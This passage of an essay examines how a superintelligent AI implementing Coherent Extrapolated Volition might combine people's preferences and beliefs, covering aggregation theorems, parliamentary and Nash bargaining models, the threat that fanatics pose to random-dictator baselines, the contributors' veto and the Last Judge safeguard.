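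This seems right for an AI looking for coherence, because at least one group will be badly surprised. It also means that the theorems are a stronger argument against trusting every agreement than against combining people's preferences.

People don't always need to agree for the same reasons, though. If you swap your apple for my orange, we agree because our tastes differ. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, accept trades like this because tastes can't be wrong, but are suspicious of trades that depend on incompatible beliefs. They require that there be a single belief that would give each person a reason to agree if everyone held it. The swap meets this requirement, but the duel doesn't, because no single belief can give both men more than an 83% chance of winning.

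### What shared beliefs restore

Suppose the two men learn that they are equally good shots. Each now has a 50% chance of winning and an expected utility of 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 5 = −2, so both want to call off the duel. An AI that maximizes the sum of their utilities would also call it off, so respecting their unanimous preference no longer conflicts with maximizing the total.

Gilboa and colleagues proved a more general version of this. They require society to respect unanimity only when everyone agrees on the probabilities of each option's outcomes. Society's values must then be a weighted sum of people's values, as in Harsanyi's theorem, and its beliefs must be a weighted combination of people's beliefs. They found this encouraging, because a ruling party might otherwise cite the impossibility theorems as an excuse for ignoring minorities. But their theorem doesn't determine the weights either.

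CEV goes further by giving everyone the facts, so it should remove most of these false agreements before the AI combines anything. Agreeing on a probability isn't enough if people haven't shared their evidence. Mongin describes an urn that contains many black balls and very few white ones. Two people each draw a ball, look at it in secret and put it back. Each then says that the total number of white balls drawn is probably odd. Someone would say this only after drawing a white ball, since the other person's ball is almost certainly black. So both must have drawn white, and the total is two, which is even. An AI would therefore get the wrong answer if it accepted their unanimous opinion instead of pooling what they had seen.

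People who start with different priors might still disagree about some things after seeing all the evidence. The AI would then have to combine their beliefs, and Dietrich (2021), in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, shows that averaging them can make the AI inconsistent over time. In his version of the duel, the second man is so reckless that he values death at 0. Averaging the two men's beliefs gives a 50% chance that the first man is stronger, a 10% chance that the second man is stronger, and a 40% chance that the second man has a better weapon. Then everyone learns that neither man has a better weapon. If the AI updates its own average, the chance that the first man is stronger rises to 83%, and the AI favours the duel. If it averages the men's updated beliefs instead, it gets 72% and opposes the duel.

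Dietrich avoids this by raising each person's probabilities to a power set by that person's weight, multiplying the results together, and rescaling them to add up to 1. Updating before or after combining then gives the same answer. He proves that, under mild conditions, an AI must combine beliefs this way, while still adding up values, to be consistent over time. But this method requires weights for people's beliefs as well as for their values.

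Shared beliefs also don't help if people reject the rules of choice the theorems assume. Zuber (2015), in *Harsanyi's theorem without the sure-thing principle*, tried to extend Harsanyi's result to people who follow looser rules, but found that it holds only if everyone, including whoever combines the preferences, maximises expected utility and has the same beliefs. If some people still rejected the sure-thing principle after extrapolation, the AI couldn't use Harsanyi's theorem without overruling them.

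People with the same beliefs can still want opposite things. Suppose both gentlemen learn that the first is a much better shot and would win 95% of the time. The first man expects +0.7 and still wants to fight, while the second expects −4.7 and would rather go home. With equal weights the total is −4, so the AI stops the duel. If it counted the first man's interests seven times as heavily, the total would be +0.2 and the duel would go ahead.

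## Bargaining over what remains

An AI that adds up people's gains and losses has to decide how much each person counts, and in the duel that decision alone could settle whether the two men fought. In bargaining, each person instead gets a fixed amount of influence and uses it on whatever matters most to them. The AI doesn't need a common scale for their feelings, because each person compares only their own gains with their own losses.

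Bargaining doesn't change people's values, so it can settle a disagreement only if some deal exists that both sides prefer to no deal. Which deals they would accept depends on the negotiation baseline, which is what they expect to happen if the talks fail. Some baselines would give enormous power to people who want to hurt others.

### An imaginary parliament

The parliamentary model began as advice for one person who doesn't know which moral theory is right. Bostrom (2009), in *Moral uncertainty*, imagines a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to how likely the person thinks it is to be true. The delegates bargain for support and then vote, and the person does whatever the parliament decides. Somebody who gives 10% probability to utilitarianism and 90% to egoism might donate part of their income to research on preventing human extinction and otherwise live selfishly,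 because the utilitarian delegates concede other issues in exchange for support on the one they care about most.

Bostrom also has the delegates believe that each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes, when in fact the option with the most votes wins. A bloc of 51 delegates out of 100 therefore expects to lose 49% of the time, which gives it a reason to offer the other 49 something. Without this belief, it could ignore them. Under the real rule, the person never has to act on an option that hardly any delegates support.

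Newberry and Ord (2021) developed the idea in more detail in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*. Their delegates can trade votes on one question for votes on another, propose new options, or agree to back a compromise. In their example, Kira is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams, and lentil curry. She would enjoy the pie most and the curry least. Of her 100 delegates, 40 care only about human welfare and favour the pie. Another 30 care about pigs but not clams and favour the linguine. Ten care about all animals and favour the curry, and the last 20 object only to pork.

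Newberry and Ord think the parliament would probably choose the curry, because no delegate strongly objects to it. But the ten delegates who care about clams seem to have nothing to offer the others in return, since dinner is the only thing on the agenda.

Arbital suggests using this model for CEV, with delegates representing people instead of theories. The fit is awkward because extrapolated people are supposed to know what the AI knows, but their delegates mustn't know how the AI will count the votes. If the delegates knew, a 51% majority would have no reason to bargain.

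### Trading one issue for another

Delegates have more to trade when they are deciding several things. Suppose Mia and Noah have equal numbers of delegates, and their village must decide whether to ban pig crates and whether to build a library or a football pitch. The table shows how much Mia and Noah value each result.

| | Ban crates | Keep crates | Library | Pitch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mia | 8 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
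| Noah | 0 | 2 | 0 | 8 |

If Mia and Noah vote against each other on both questions, each expects to win each question half the time, so each expects 4 + 1 = 5. If Mia votes for the pitch and Noah votes for the ban, each gets 8. They still disagree about both questions, but both prefer this deal.

A small group has less to offer. In the village of 90 bacon eaters and 10 activists, the activists start with a 10% chance of banning the crates. Each bacon eater values cheap bacon at 1 and has a 90% chance of keeping it, so the activists must offer each of them something worth more than 0.9 in return for the ban. If the activists vote with the majority on another question, the majority's chance of winning it rises from 90% to 100%. That is worth 0.1 to each bacon eater if the question matters as much to them as the bacon does. The activists would have to give way on at least ten such questions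 to get the ban.

Giving that up may be worthwhile for people who care mostly about pigs, and they would have to give up less if the AI could make equally cheap bacon without crates. But having to make this trade makes Arbital's reassurance to animal activists less certain, because in a parliament a minority with strong feelings can protect something only if the majority wants other things more.

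The fixed number of delegates also limits how much anyone can gain from feeling strongly. Activists who regarded every question as a catastrophe might win everything under a simple sum of preferences, but with delegates they would still have only 10% of the votes.

Newberry and Ord point out a problem with taking decisions one at a time. If three equal groups of delegates had the rankings that Rosa, Sam and Tom started with, the parliament's preferences would also be circular. Separate votes can also produce a set of results that everyone likes less than another set, as Mia and Noah's would without a trade. Deciding everything at once solves both problems, but no human could consider all of a lifetime's choices together. A very capable AI might come closer, for example by having the delegates vote just once, on what kind of AI should take over.

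### Multiplying the gains

The parliamentary model doesn't specify which deal the delegates will reach. Mathematicians and economists have more exact theories of bargaining, and the standard one comes from John Nash. Suppose an outcome is worth u₁ to one person and u₂ to the other, and the baseline is worth d₁ and d₂. The *Nash bargaining solution* considers only outcomes that leave neither person below the baseline, and picks the one that maximises the product of their gains:

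(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂)

The Nash bargaining solution chooses the option that maximizes the product of everyone's gains, however many people there are. For two people, Nash showed in 1950 that it is the only solution with four properties. It leaves no way to make one person better off without making the other worse off, and it treats people in identical positions alike. It also stays the same if you remove options that wouldn't have been chosen, or measure someone's utility on a different scale.

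The last property deals with the problem that Rosa's scale caused when the values were added. With each person's worst outcome as the baseline, half paving gives Rosa a gain of 0.3, Sam 1 and Tom 0.6 on the original figures, so the product is 0.18. The other two plans each leave somebody with a gain of 0, so their products are 0. If Rosa's scale runs from 0 to 5, the product for half paving rises to 0.9 and the others stay at 0. If the AI has to pick one of the three plans, it therefore picks half paving on either scale, whereas adding the values changed the choice from half paving to no paving.

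But the result now depends on the baseline. Suppose Mia and Noah are dividing £10 and would get nothing if they failed to agree. An even split gives the largest product of their gains, 5 × 5 = 25. If Mia would get £4 without a deal and Noah would still get nothing, Mia has less to lose from walking away, so the best split gives her £7 and Noah £3. Each then gains £3 compared with having no deal.

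Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, apply Nash's solution to moral theories, giving more weight to those the decision-maker thinks more likely. They note that nothing in the world determines what would happen if bargaining between theories failed, so somebody has to choose a baseline. They consider giving each theory its worst available outcome, doing nothing, or drawing one theory by lot and following it completely (a *random dictator*).

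When there are only two options and each side wants a different one, the Nash solution is a lottery in which each side's chance of winning equals its weight, provided the baseline is each side's worst outcome. If Mia wants to push the man off the bridge and Noah doesn't, equal weights mean a coin toss, which is also how Arbital would settle a dispute over juice. If each side values its favourite at 1 and the other's at 0, the coin toss gives a product of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Adding a compromise worth 0.7 to both would give 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, so the Nash solution would pick the compromise instead.

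Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively conclude that, for handling moral uncertainty, bargaining is worse than at least one method that weights each theory's values by its probability and adds them up. Their conclusion doesn't cover bargaining between people, who, unlike moral theories, can say what they would do without a deal.

### Finding out what the dispute is about

People may miss a good third option because they haven't worked out what they want. London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, give the example of an arborist and a baker who find a rare orange. At first they see only two options, dividing it or fighting over it. After some thought, the arborist realises she wants the seeds and the baker realises he wants the rind, so each can have all of what they want.

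London and Mohseni call this *value refinement*. You take an option you had treated as one thing, distinguish versions of it, and work out how much you value each. They assume you can't expect this to raise or lower the option's value on average. Suppose you value dividing the orange at 5, then realise it could mean either of two equally likely arrangements, worth 8 and 2 to you. The average is still 5, but you can now choose the one worth 8. They prove that if you lose nothing by thinking first, and you believe the versions might differ in value, you should expect to gain by doing so.

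Their next theorem is about two people in a *zero-sum* conflict, where whatever one gains the other loses. Each has two actions, and one person splits an action into two versions. Sometimes both people prefer the same version, so they can drop the other and their combined payoff rises above zero. When they prefer different versions, their combined payoff is still at least zero on average. So the best stable outcome has a higher expected total than before the split.

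The result holds only if both people start with the same beliefs about how the refinement might turn out and think it could reveal something other than pure opposition. The proof also assumes that changes that help one person don't tend to hurt the other. London and Mohseni accept that the result doesn't apply to games such as chess and poker. The result also concerns the total for both people, so one of them could still lose.

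A third theorem applies value refinement to Nash bargaining. Two people dividing a good discover that it has two parts, which they may value differently. According to the theorem, both should expect to do better than if they had to divide both parts in the same proportion. The benefit is greatest when their priorities are exactly opposite, as with the seeds and the rind. Each person's payoff can then double, because each gets all of the part they want instead of half of everything.

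The proof relies on the claim that neither person's Nash payoff can fall if more divisions become possible and the baseline stays the same, which isn't always true. Suppose Mia and Noah are sharing flour and sugar. For both of them, the value of each ingredient rises steadily up to a 60% share, and any more adds nothing. An even split of both ingredients is worth 0.83 to each person, out of a possible 1. They then discover that Noah wants only flour, while flour accounts for 70% of what Mia wants and sugar for 30%. The Nash solution now gives Noah 60% of the flour, which is worth 1 to him. Mia gets the sugar and 40% of the flour, which is worth 0.77 to her, down from 0.83.

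The theorem requires extra flour always to be worth a little more, but adjusting the example to meet this requirement would barely change the figures. Averaging over what they might have discovered doesn't help either. If sugar had been equally likely to be what they both wanted most, Mia would have lost either way. The theorem therefore seems to need a further condition. If Mia and Noah were equally likely to end up in either position, both would expect to gain, since the average of 0.77 and 1 is more than 0.83.

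In CEV, extrapolation should refine people's values before they bargain, which would reveal many trades that they can't see now, such as giving the baker the orange's rind and the arborist its seeds. It could also reveal conflicts. If the baker discovered that he really wanted to keep the seeds from the arborist, that trade wouldn't resolve their disagreement.

### When people have something to trade

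In their Forethought essay, MacAskill and Moorhouse are more hopeful about trade than about convergence. People can trade for moral reasons as well as selfish ones. If Annie cares a lot about recycling and Bob cares a lot about litter, Bob can agree to start recycling if Annie stops littering, and both will think the world has improved.

The same could happen on a much larger scale. Suppose most people want a pleasant, familiar utopia and a small group are total utilitarians. The majority could have the Milky Way and the utilitarians could have the other galaxies within reach. Each side would get nearly everything it wanted. People could also agree on what MacAskill and Moorhouse call hybrid goods. If one group values bliss and another values wisdom, they could create a society of people who are both very blissful and very wise.

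AI could make such deals easier to find and enforce, because it might search far more possible trades than people could and write contracts that nobody could break. A minority who cared about the welfare of digital minds could then pay everyone else to treat those minds well, provided this didn't cost much.

Trade helps much less if both sides always want more resources and each has a very specific idea of how to use them. Mia's ideal is unbroken bliss and Noah's is getting what you want, and there may be no hybrid that either thinks is much good. They could divide the galaxies between them, but they would gain little beyond what each could do with their own share.

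Having similar values can even make trade harder. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine two people who both think worship matters most but worship different gods. Neither can offer the other much, because no act of worship would satisfy both. Either might do better trading with someone who cares mainly about the environment. In London and Mohseni's orange example, the arborist and the baker likewise did so well because they wanted different parts of the orange.

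The timing of the bargain also matters. Many people today might be content with comfortable lives, so a deal made now could give them most of what they want using relatively few resources. If they bargained after becoming very rich, they might want galaxies as well.

### What one per cent could demand

All these trades involve people who want something for themselves or for the world. In *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, Thomas Cederborg asks what fanatics could achieve in the parliament if they wanted the AI to punish everyone else as heretics and weren't bluffing to get a better deal.

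The fanatics' delegates and the heretics' delegates both believe that even a few votes for the maximum punishment have some chance of winning. The heretics' delegates will give up a great deal to avoid that punishment, so the fanatics' delegates offer to support a lesser one if nearly everybody else does the same. The heretics' delegates accept because they prefer a large chance of the lesser punishment to a small chance of the maximum one.

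In a 2023 note on Arbital, Yudkowsky gives figures for a simpler version. Suppose 1% of people would create a hell for everyone else, and the other 99% would create a heaven. For those 99%, heaven is worth 1, nothing is worth 0, and hell is worth −100. If the talks fail, the AI draws one person at random to decide everything. The expected value of the draw to an ordinary person is:

0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01

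The 1% can now demand all the resources in the universe in return for doing no harm. Everyone else would get 0, which is better than −0.01, so they should agree. If hell were 1,000 times as bad as heaven is good, the draw would be worth −9.01 to them. The 99% should then accept even a guaranteed punishment of −9, which is nine times as bad as heaven is good.

In a real majority vote, the 1% would lose. The parliament does decide by majority vote, but the delegates first bargain as if chance would decide. By the time they vote, nearly all of them have agreed to support the deal, so it wins with an overwhelming majority.

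Newberry and Ord object to calling their method a random dictator, because the delegates bargain first and may end up voting for a compromise. This is a fair point about the vote itself, but a delegate deciding whether to accept a compromise still has to consider what happens without one, and the random draw determines that. The danger is also smaller in the setting they had in mind, where one person is unsure about morality. That person can give no weight to a theory that tells them to torture everyone who rejects it, whereas CEV includes every living person.

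Yudkowsky accepts the objection. He calls people who genuinely want to wreck what others value *spoilants*, and agrees that the problem is "more-than-sufficient reason" not to use a random dictator as the baseline. He adds that anyone who can't reliably spot such a flaw, possibly including himself, isn't reliably smart enough to implement CEV. He also thinks CEV probably wasn't a good thing for unenhanced humans to attempt anyway.

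### Starting from nothing

Suppose instead that the AI does nothing if the talks fail, an outcome worth 0 to everyone. The 1% can still offer to take all the resources and do no harm, but the other 99% would get 0 with or without the deal. They have no reason to accept it, and even less reason to accept a punishment of −9, so the threat of hell no longer gives the 1% any leverage.

Spite can still win someone a larger share, though. Suppose an AI can bake 20 cakes for ten people. Nine of them care only about their own cake and value each one at 1. The tenth also values each of his own cakes at 1, but loses 1 for every cake someone else gets. With a baseline of no cake, the Nash solution gives the nine people one cake each and the spiteful man 11. His utility is 11 − 9 = 2, and the others get 1 each. If he had cared only about his own cake, everyone would have received two cakes.

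A baseline of 0 is much safer than a random dictator, but it still rewards people for resenting what others have. Like leaving a disagreement alone, it also favours anyone who is happy with how things are. For example, if the pigs are already in crates, doing nothing isn't worth 0 to the activists in any ordinary sense.

People can also make threats that they have no wish to carry out. In an example from MacAskill and Moorhouse, Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, so Alice could threaten to mistreat a great many animals unless Bob gives her resources. A fixed baseline would stop this inside the parliament, because the AI would do nothing if the talks failed, whatever Alice said. But if the baseline is the world as it would be without the AI, Alice could start keeping thousands of animals before the talks began, and Bob would then have more to fear if they failed.

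Carrying out even a few threats could be disastrous. If the same resources can produce either 1 unit of good or 100 units of harm, using 1% of them to carry out threats would cancel all the good done with the other 99%. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore think it is worth trying hard to prevent threats, even if that means giving up something else of value. They say they haven't studied the subject in much depth, and they aren't sure that people with different values would agree to a legal system that reliably prevented threats, or that such a system would last.

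### A say over preferences about yourself

Cederborg proposes the rule that would protect the Reds, which gives people a say over others' hostile preferences about them. In the parliament, the fanatics' delegates could no longer get the maximum punishment by voting for it, so the heretics would not have to make concessions to avoid it. The rule protects everyone equally without giving anyone extra votes.

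Cederborg argues that some such protection is necessary for any AI that does what a group wants, including every version of CEV. An ordinary man called Steve would be only one of the billions of people deciding which preferences about him the AI adopts. Cederborg concludes that Steve has no good reason to expect the AI to help rather than hurt him.

That seems too strong for the 2004 coherence rules. Fanatics who make up 1% of humanity couldn't produce strong agreement on hurting Steve, and his own opposition would count against them. Like the Reds, he has more to fear from being hated by 95% of people. How worried he should be therefore depends on what most people would want for him after extrapolation, and many may want something kind. The objection has much more force against the random-dictator baseline, where a few fanatics are enough to put him at risk.

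Extrapolation might also remove the malice, as it would Fred's. Some fanatics may believe in heresy only because of factual mistakes about religion, and lose interest in punishing it once they know the truth. This would help, but with a random dictator it would have to work on nearly everyone. If 1% of people are malicious, they gain this leverage once hell is more than 99 times as bad as heaven is good. If extrapolation cut their share to one in a million, hell would have to be about a million times as bad as heaven is good. Cederborg thinks a sufficiently clever AI could always invent something worse.

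### Objectors who can't be bought

Another proposal limits the delegates to options that leave everyone at least as well off as they would be if nobody had built a superintelligent AI. This rules out hell, which would make the heretics worse off. A random dictator could choose only among the remaining options.

Cederborg replies that there may be no options left. He imagines Bob, who thinks a powerful AI has a duty to punish heretics and would rather have no such AI than one that neglects this duty, whatever else it offers him. Dave is a heretic who would rather have no AI than be punished. An AI that punishes Dave makes him worse off than the baseline of having no AI, and one that spares him makes Bob worse off, so these two people are enough to rule out every option for billions of others.

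The spiteful man would have agreed in exchange for enough cake, but Bob objects to who is in charge, and extra cake doesn't change that. People often care about who is in charge for its own sake. For example, someone might refuse to live under a ruler they considered wicked even if the ruler made them rich.

One response is to make the baseline an AI that exists but does nothing. Bob then can't complain that a proposal would create an unethical AI, since there is one already. But another objector might think that an AI that never acts isn't in charge of anything. For him, things would get worse only when the AI did something without punishing Dave. For almost any baseline, there could be someone among billions of people whose objection still applies.

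Extrapolation could change Bob's mind, but it would have to change the mind of everyone like him, whatever their reasons. Designers could also look for an extrapolation method that reliably turned people like Bob into people who would take the cake. Cederborg thinks this would be a mistake. He would rather extrapolate Bob honestly and give Dave a say over demands about Dave.

That would protect Dave from punishment, but it might not satisfy Bob, who could still object to an AI that let heretics go free. The AI could overrule Bob and help everyone else, or respect his objection and do nothing, which would leave everyone without its help.

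## Whether the disagreeing parties would accept the outcome

Bob will never accept an outcome that Dave can live with, but most people who lose an argument are less stubborn. A villager who loses his cheap bacon might grumble but admit the decision was fair, or he might visit the crates and change his mind. These are different ways of accepting an outcome, and different arguments for CEV rely on different ones.

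### Four tests of acceptance

One test of acceptance is whether people would agree to a procedure before they know its result. Two others are whether they would endorse the result as they are now and whether they would endorse it after extrapolation. A fourth comes from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who thought people should follow principles that nobody could reasonably reject. This test compares how badly an outcome treats somebody with how badly the alternatives would treat others, whether or not that person likes the outcome.

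An outcome can pass some of these tests and fail the rest.

| | Agreed in advance | Endorses it now | Would endorse it after extrapolation | Cannot reasonably reject it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noah agrees to toss a coin for the juice, and loses | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Fred insists on getting whatever he asks for, and gets box A | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| The AI stops Fred from killing Steve | No | No | Yes | Yes |
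| A Red agrees to majority rule, and the majority votes to harm the Reds | Yes | No | No | No |

Noah has no complaint, because the toss was fair and a disappointing drink does him little harm. The Red also agreed to a procedure, but agreeing to a vote doesn't oblige anyone to accept whatever the voters do to them. Fred got what he asked for, but he can fairly complain that someone who knew where the diamond was let him take the wrong box.

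After extrapolation, somebody might also endorse an outcome that they could reasonably reject. For example, a nurse might become so generous that she would happily work every night shift, but a rota that gave her all of them would still be unfair.

CEV relies mainly on what people would want after extrapolation. It doesn't guarantee that each person would endorse the combined result, because other people's extrapolated volitions can outweigh theirs. When a reader asked what would happen if someone disagreed with the outcome, Yudkowsky replied that his own extrapolated volition might differ from humanity's, or the extrapolation might have gone wrong. Either way, he would have no obligation to change his mind. People who disliked the outcome would have to live with it without an explanation, because he didn't want the AI to argue with people or show them its reasoning, in case they stopped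 working out their own philosophies.

Yudkowsky thinks friends should go by what a person endorses now. If Fred has heard a friend's argument and still disagrees, the friend should accept that, because humans are bad at extrapolating one another and too keen to interfere. Yudkowsky thinks a very powerful AI needs different rules. He sees little moral difference between shooting Fred and giving him a genie that warns him his wish is dangerous, then kills him by granting it when he insists.

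John Rawls hoped that present-day people could reach an *overlapping consensus*, in which people with different beliefs accept the same principle for their own reasons. For example, a Catholic and an atheist might both support freedom of worship, the Catholic because faith must be voluntary and the atheist because she thinks the state should stay out of religion. Rawls contrasted this with a *modus vivendi*, a truce that each side keeps only because it isn't strong enough to win. The two can look the same from outside until one side gets stronger.

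### Agreeing on a method

Arbital's main argument is that the disagreeing parties could agree on a method in advance. The two scientists who dispute the electron's mass, for example, could agree to give an AI the rules of probability and a preference for simple explanations, then let it work out the answer. Arbital notes that agreeing is easier before the AI has produced an answer, or if it never tells them the answer.

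The comparison is weak in one respect, because whichever scientist is wrong will change his mind when he sees the evidence, but Alice might lose to Bob under CEV and still want what she wanted before. According to Arbital, if Alice expects this and wants to persuade Carol, Dennis and Evelyn to use her volition instead of Bob's, she would have to show that hers is more likely to match theirs. But if the aim is to match theirs, they might as well extrapolate everyone. Arbital calls this the obvious *Schelling point*, an option people settle on because it stands out. They could then set up checks to make sure that whoever builds the AI later keeps to the plan.

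Alice and Bob might both agree to extrapolation only because each expects it to favour their own side. Suppose each values their own side's victory at 1, the other side's at 0, and a fight over the AI at 0.3, because a fight would destroy so much. If each is 90% sure that extrapolation will favour them, both prefer it to fighting, but at least one of them is badly mistaken.

However, if both thought the chances were even, each would expect 0.5 and would still agree. This agreement is better justified than the duel, which no shared belief could have justified to both men. But if Alice later learned that she had only a 20% chance of winning, she would rather fight, and the agreement could break down unless the checks they had set up made fighting impossible.

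### Advice between enemies

In a thought experiment, Yudkowsky applies the same idea to people who hate each other. Al-Qaeda programmers are close to finishing a superintelligent AI. They want Islam to spread across the galaxies, but they are cautious and know they could make a mistake that would horrify future Muslim scholars. One of them suggests imagining that an atheistic American Jew is building the AI instead, and asking what advice would stop even him from ruining the future of Islam.

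A colleague proposes telling him to study the Qur'an and do what it says. The others point out that he would never take this advice, and might misread the book if he did. They need advice that can correct his errors even if he doesn't know he is making them. They also need to give him a reason to follow it, and the best reason is that he would want them to follow it too.

Yudkowsky thinks they would tell him not to trust his present self and to extrapolate a wiser one. They couldn't expect him to include only Muslims, so they would ask him to include everyone. Because only about a quarter of the world is Muslim, they would also ask him to extrapolate to a medium distance, which they believe is far enough for everyone else to accept Islam. Yudkowsky says he follows the advice he would give them.

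Similarly, when anybody tells Yudkowsky what to do with an AI, he will delete their name from the advice before reading it. Dennis therefore can't recommend giving the world to Dennis, but he can still identify himself by description. He might recommend giving the world to the tallest man in his village, after checking that he is the tallest. The programmers might recommend giving wise people more weight, expecting the wise to be Muslims. Yudkowsky strongly dislikes weighting people by wisdom or kindness, and says that programmers who chose the criteria would be taking over the world by proxy.

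The thought experiment also covers only some of the people who might fight. Yudkowsky sets aside anyone who wants to rule the world and anyone who doesn't worry about being wrong. He says he doesn't know whether the remaining projects would have anything to fight over. He thinks they could agree not to care, as long as they didn't know either.

Their agreement may therefore depend on nobody checking the outcome in advance. Yudkowsky would sternly warn the programmers against checking that humanity ended up following Islam. If everybody was going to become an atheist, he wouldn't want them to find out. People do keep promises that turn out badly for them, as Noah does when he loses the toss. But the programmers would lose what they regard as the whole point of the future, which is much more than the drink Noah lost.

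### The people who can refuse

Even cautious enemies who accepted extrapolation would have to agree on how much each person counts. The commenter on the Arbital article who listed rival ways of weighting people says the natural way to prevent a fight over AI is to give each person enough influence that they have no reason to start one. Equal weights would give almost every researcher, investor and regulator a reason to fight, since each would have far less influence than they have now.

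Suppose a town of 100 people earns £100 a day, and one woman gets £20 of it. Equal shares would leave her with £1, so she refuses. If cooperation would raise the town's income to £10,000, her equal share would be £100, and she would do better by accepting. But if she wants to decide how a fifth of the town's money is spent, growth won't persuade her to accept equal shares.

Arbital defends "the people who are still alive" as a simple boundary that includes everyone involved in politics today. The dead can't complain or withdraw their support, and other mammals aren't funding the project or getting angry about being left out. By this reasoning, people are included because they could cause trouble if they were left out.

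Yet Arbital also includes babies and isolated tribes who have never heard of AI. It argues that it would be unkind to ignore powerless people who will have to live in the future the AI creates, and adds that their relatives might take offence. Kindness and the need for support both favour including every living human, but they conflict over how much weight to give the investor. If he could wreck the project, the need for support is a reason to give him more weight than a baby, but fairness is not.

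The commenter's approach would produce something like Rawls's modus vivendi. Powerful people may refuse any other arrangement, but someone could reasonably reject this one on the baby's behalf.

### A selfish majority

Equal weights can also produce results that are hard to accept. In 2004, Yudkowsky considered the possibility that only 20% of people would care about others after extrapolation. The other 80% wouldn't vote for anything that hurt themselves, but they might vote for the rule that lets people torture minds on their own computers, because it would harm nobody with a vote and upset only the 20%. They might also vote to exclude the 20% from later decisions, or to make sure that the 20% grew up selfish too.

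Yudkowsky called this "a real possibility". His intuition was that most people do wish to be better, but he called it worthless as evidence. He pointed out that a kind minority of 20% could account for all the famous historical examples of kindness, since people write little about everyone else.

He argued that an AI that extrapolates human minds will take into account people's horror at a terrible outcome, because that horror comes from human minds. This was his answer to people who imagine such an outcome and conclude that humanity can't be trusted. It is reassuring if nearly everyone would be horrified, but in the case he was worried about, only a fifth of people would be.

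In Arbital's version, 90% of people want to own artificial slaves and would get their way even in the parliamentary model. The people building the AI are in the minority. Arbital concedes that this undermines all the builders' usual reasons for sharing control. Being fair to the 90% would be unfair to the slaves. The 90% never supported the project, so the builders wouldn't be betraying their supporters. The builders also couldn't defer to humanity's better judgment, because even after extrapolation they would think it was worse than their own.

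Everybody might have agreed to this procedure in advance, and 90% of people would endorse the result after extrapolation. But under Scanlon's test, the slaves could reasonably reject the arrangement even though they had no vote, because they lose nearly everything, while an owner who had to give them up would lose a pleasure. However, someone has to decide what counts as reasonable, and the 90% would still disagree after hearing every argument about slavery.

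### The contributors' veto

Arbital suggests a way for the builders to guard against such a majority without taking control themselves:

1. The AI extrapolates everyone alive and works out what they coherently want.
2. It separately extrapolates the people who contributed to the project, giving more weight to those who contributed more. They can only approve or reject the first result.
3. If they approve, the AI carries it out.
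4. If they reject it, the AI extrapolates everybody again, but leaves out any part of a person's decision-making that would ignore other people's wishes and welfare if it had unchecked power.
5. The contributors vote on this fallback. If they reject it too, the AI shuts down safely and people think again.

The contributors are supposed to block the first result only if it is too horrible to allow, so the AI would ignore any wish they had to reject it just because they would prefer the fallback. It would also ignore everyone else's worries about a veto, so that the threat of one didn't change what they asked for.

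The veto gives contributors some assurance that they won't regret having built the AI. It also partly answers the commenter, since researchers and investors would have more say than they would under an equal vote. But it won't satisfy an investor who wants a larger share of an acceptable future, because the veto only lets him block outcomes he finds horrible.

People whose selfish wishes the fallback leaves out would probably object. Arbital replies that their objection defeats itself, because if people with power may ignore others, the objectors can't complain about being ignored. This reply is meant to show that they have no reasonable ground to reject the outcome, not that they would like it.

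This argument works well against Dennis, but less well against someone who would treat every human kindly and sees nothing wrong with owning artificial people. He ignores the welfare of others only if artificial people count as others, and he and the contributors disagree about that.

A farmer who had nothing to do with the project may also be horrified by slavery, but the veto protects her wishes only if the contributors share her horror. If they belonged to the selfish 90%, they would approve the result and she would have no further say. The contributors might instead reject a future that she and nearly everyone else would love. According to Arbital, fairness doesn't oblige people to run a machine they would regret building. That seems right, and it explains why the contributors are entitled to refuse, but it gives the farmer no reason to be pleased if they do.

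### The Last Judge

The Last Judge, who checks that the AI's answer makes sense, is a simpler safeguard. Yudkowsky imagines a tolerant, broad-minded person who looks at the predicted outcome and answers yes or no. He thought programmers had no right to steer a running CEV, but could always switch it off before the final decision. Arbital suggests putting a volunteer judge in a room with explosives that go off if the answer is no, so that the programmers learn only the judge's answer. The prediction might also damage or manipulate the mind of anyone who sees it.

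The contributors' veto relies on what contributors would think after extrapolation, whereas the Last Judge is a present-day person. Yudkowsky worries about relying on present-day reactions. If Americans in 1800 had seen the year 2000, he writes, abolitionists might have been glad about the end of slavery, but most would have recoiled from interracial marriage. He thinks any future, however good, will contain something that horrifies us. Arbital has a similar example, in which ancient Greeks peek at their own CEV and are appalled to find no glorious deaths in battle.

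Suppose nine out of ten predicted futures would be good, and a judge approves 80% of the good ones and 30% of the bad ones. The judge approves 75% of futures overall, and only 4% of those are bad, compared with 10% before the check. But 18% of the time the judge rejects a good future. Yudkowsky says that a rejection leaves humanity no worse off. That is true only if nobody builds something more dangerous in the meantime, and he thought somebody probably would.

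A judge makes the outcome easier to accept for people who would be horrified by the same things as the judge. A devout woman may not trust an atheist judge to notice what is wrong with a world where nobody prays, and he may not trust her, as judge, to approve such a world. Yudkowsky would want the al-Qaeda programmers to surround their Last Judge with safeguards against the temptation to meddle, and if he follows his own advice, he should surround his judge with them too.

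### Which compromises people think are best

No AI has computed the combined result, so researchers can't ask people whether they accept it, but they have asked about smaller decisions. In *Intuitions of Compromise*, Moore, Choi and Levine (2024) compared choosing a compromise by adding up everyone's benefits with choosing one by multiplying them, as in the Nash bargaining solution. Participants imagined that a health department had three proposals affecting three groups of equal size, and chose the "best compromise". The proposals would shorten waiting times or journeys, reduce the cost of a medical visit, or lengthen lives.

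In one scenario, a proposal would cut the cost of a visit by $1 for one group and by $101 for each of the other two. Another would cut it by $51 for all three groups. The savings from the first proposal have a larger sum ($203 against $153), but those from the second have a larger product (132,651 against 10,201).

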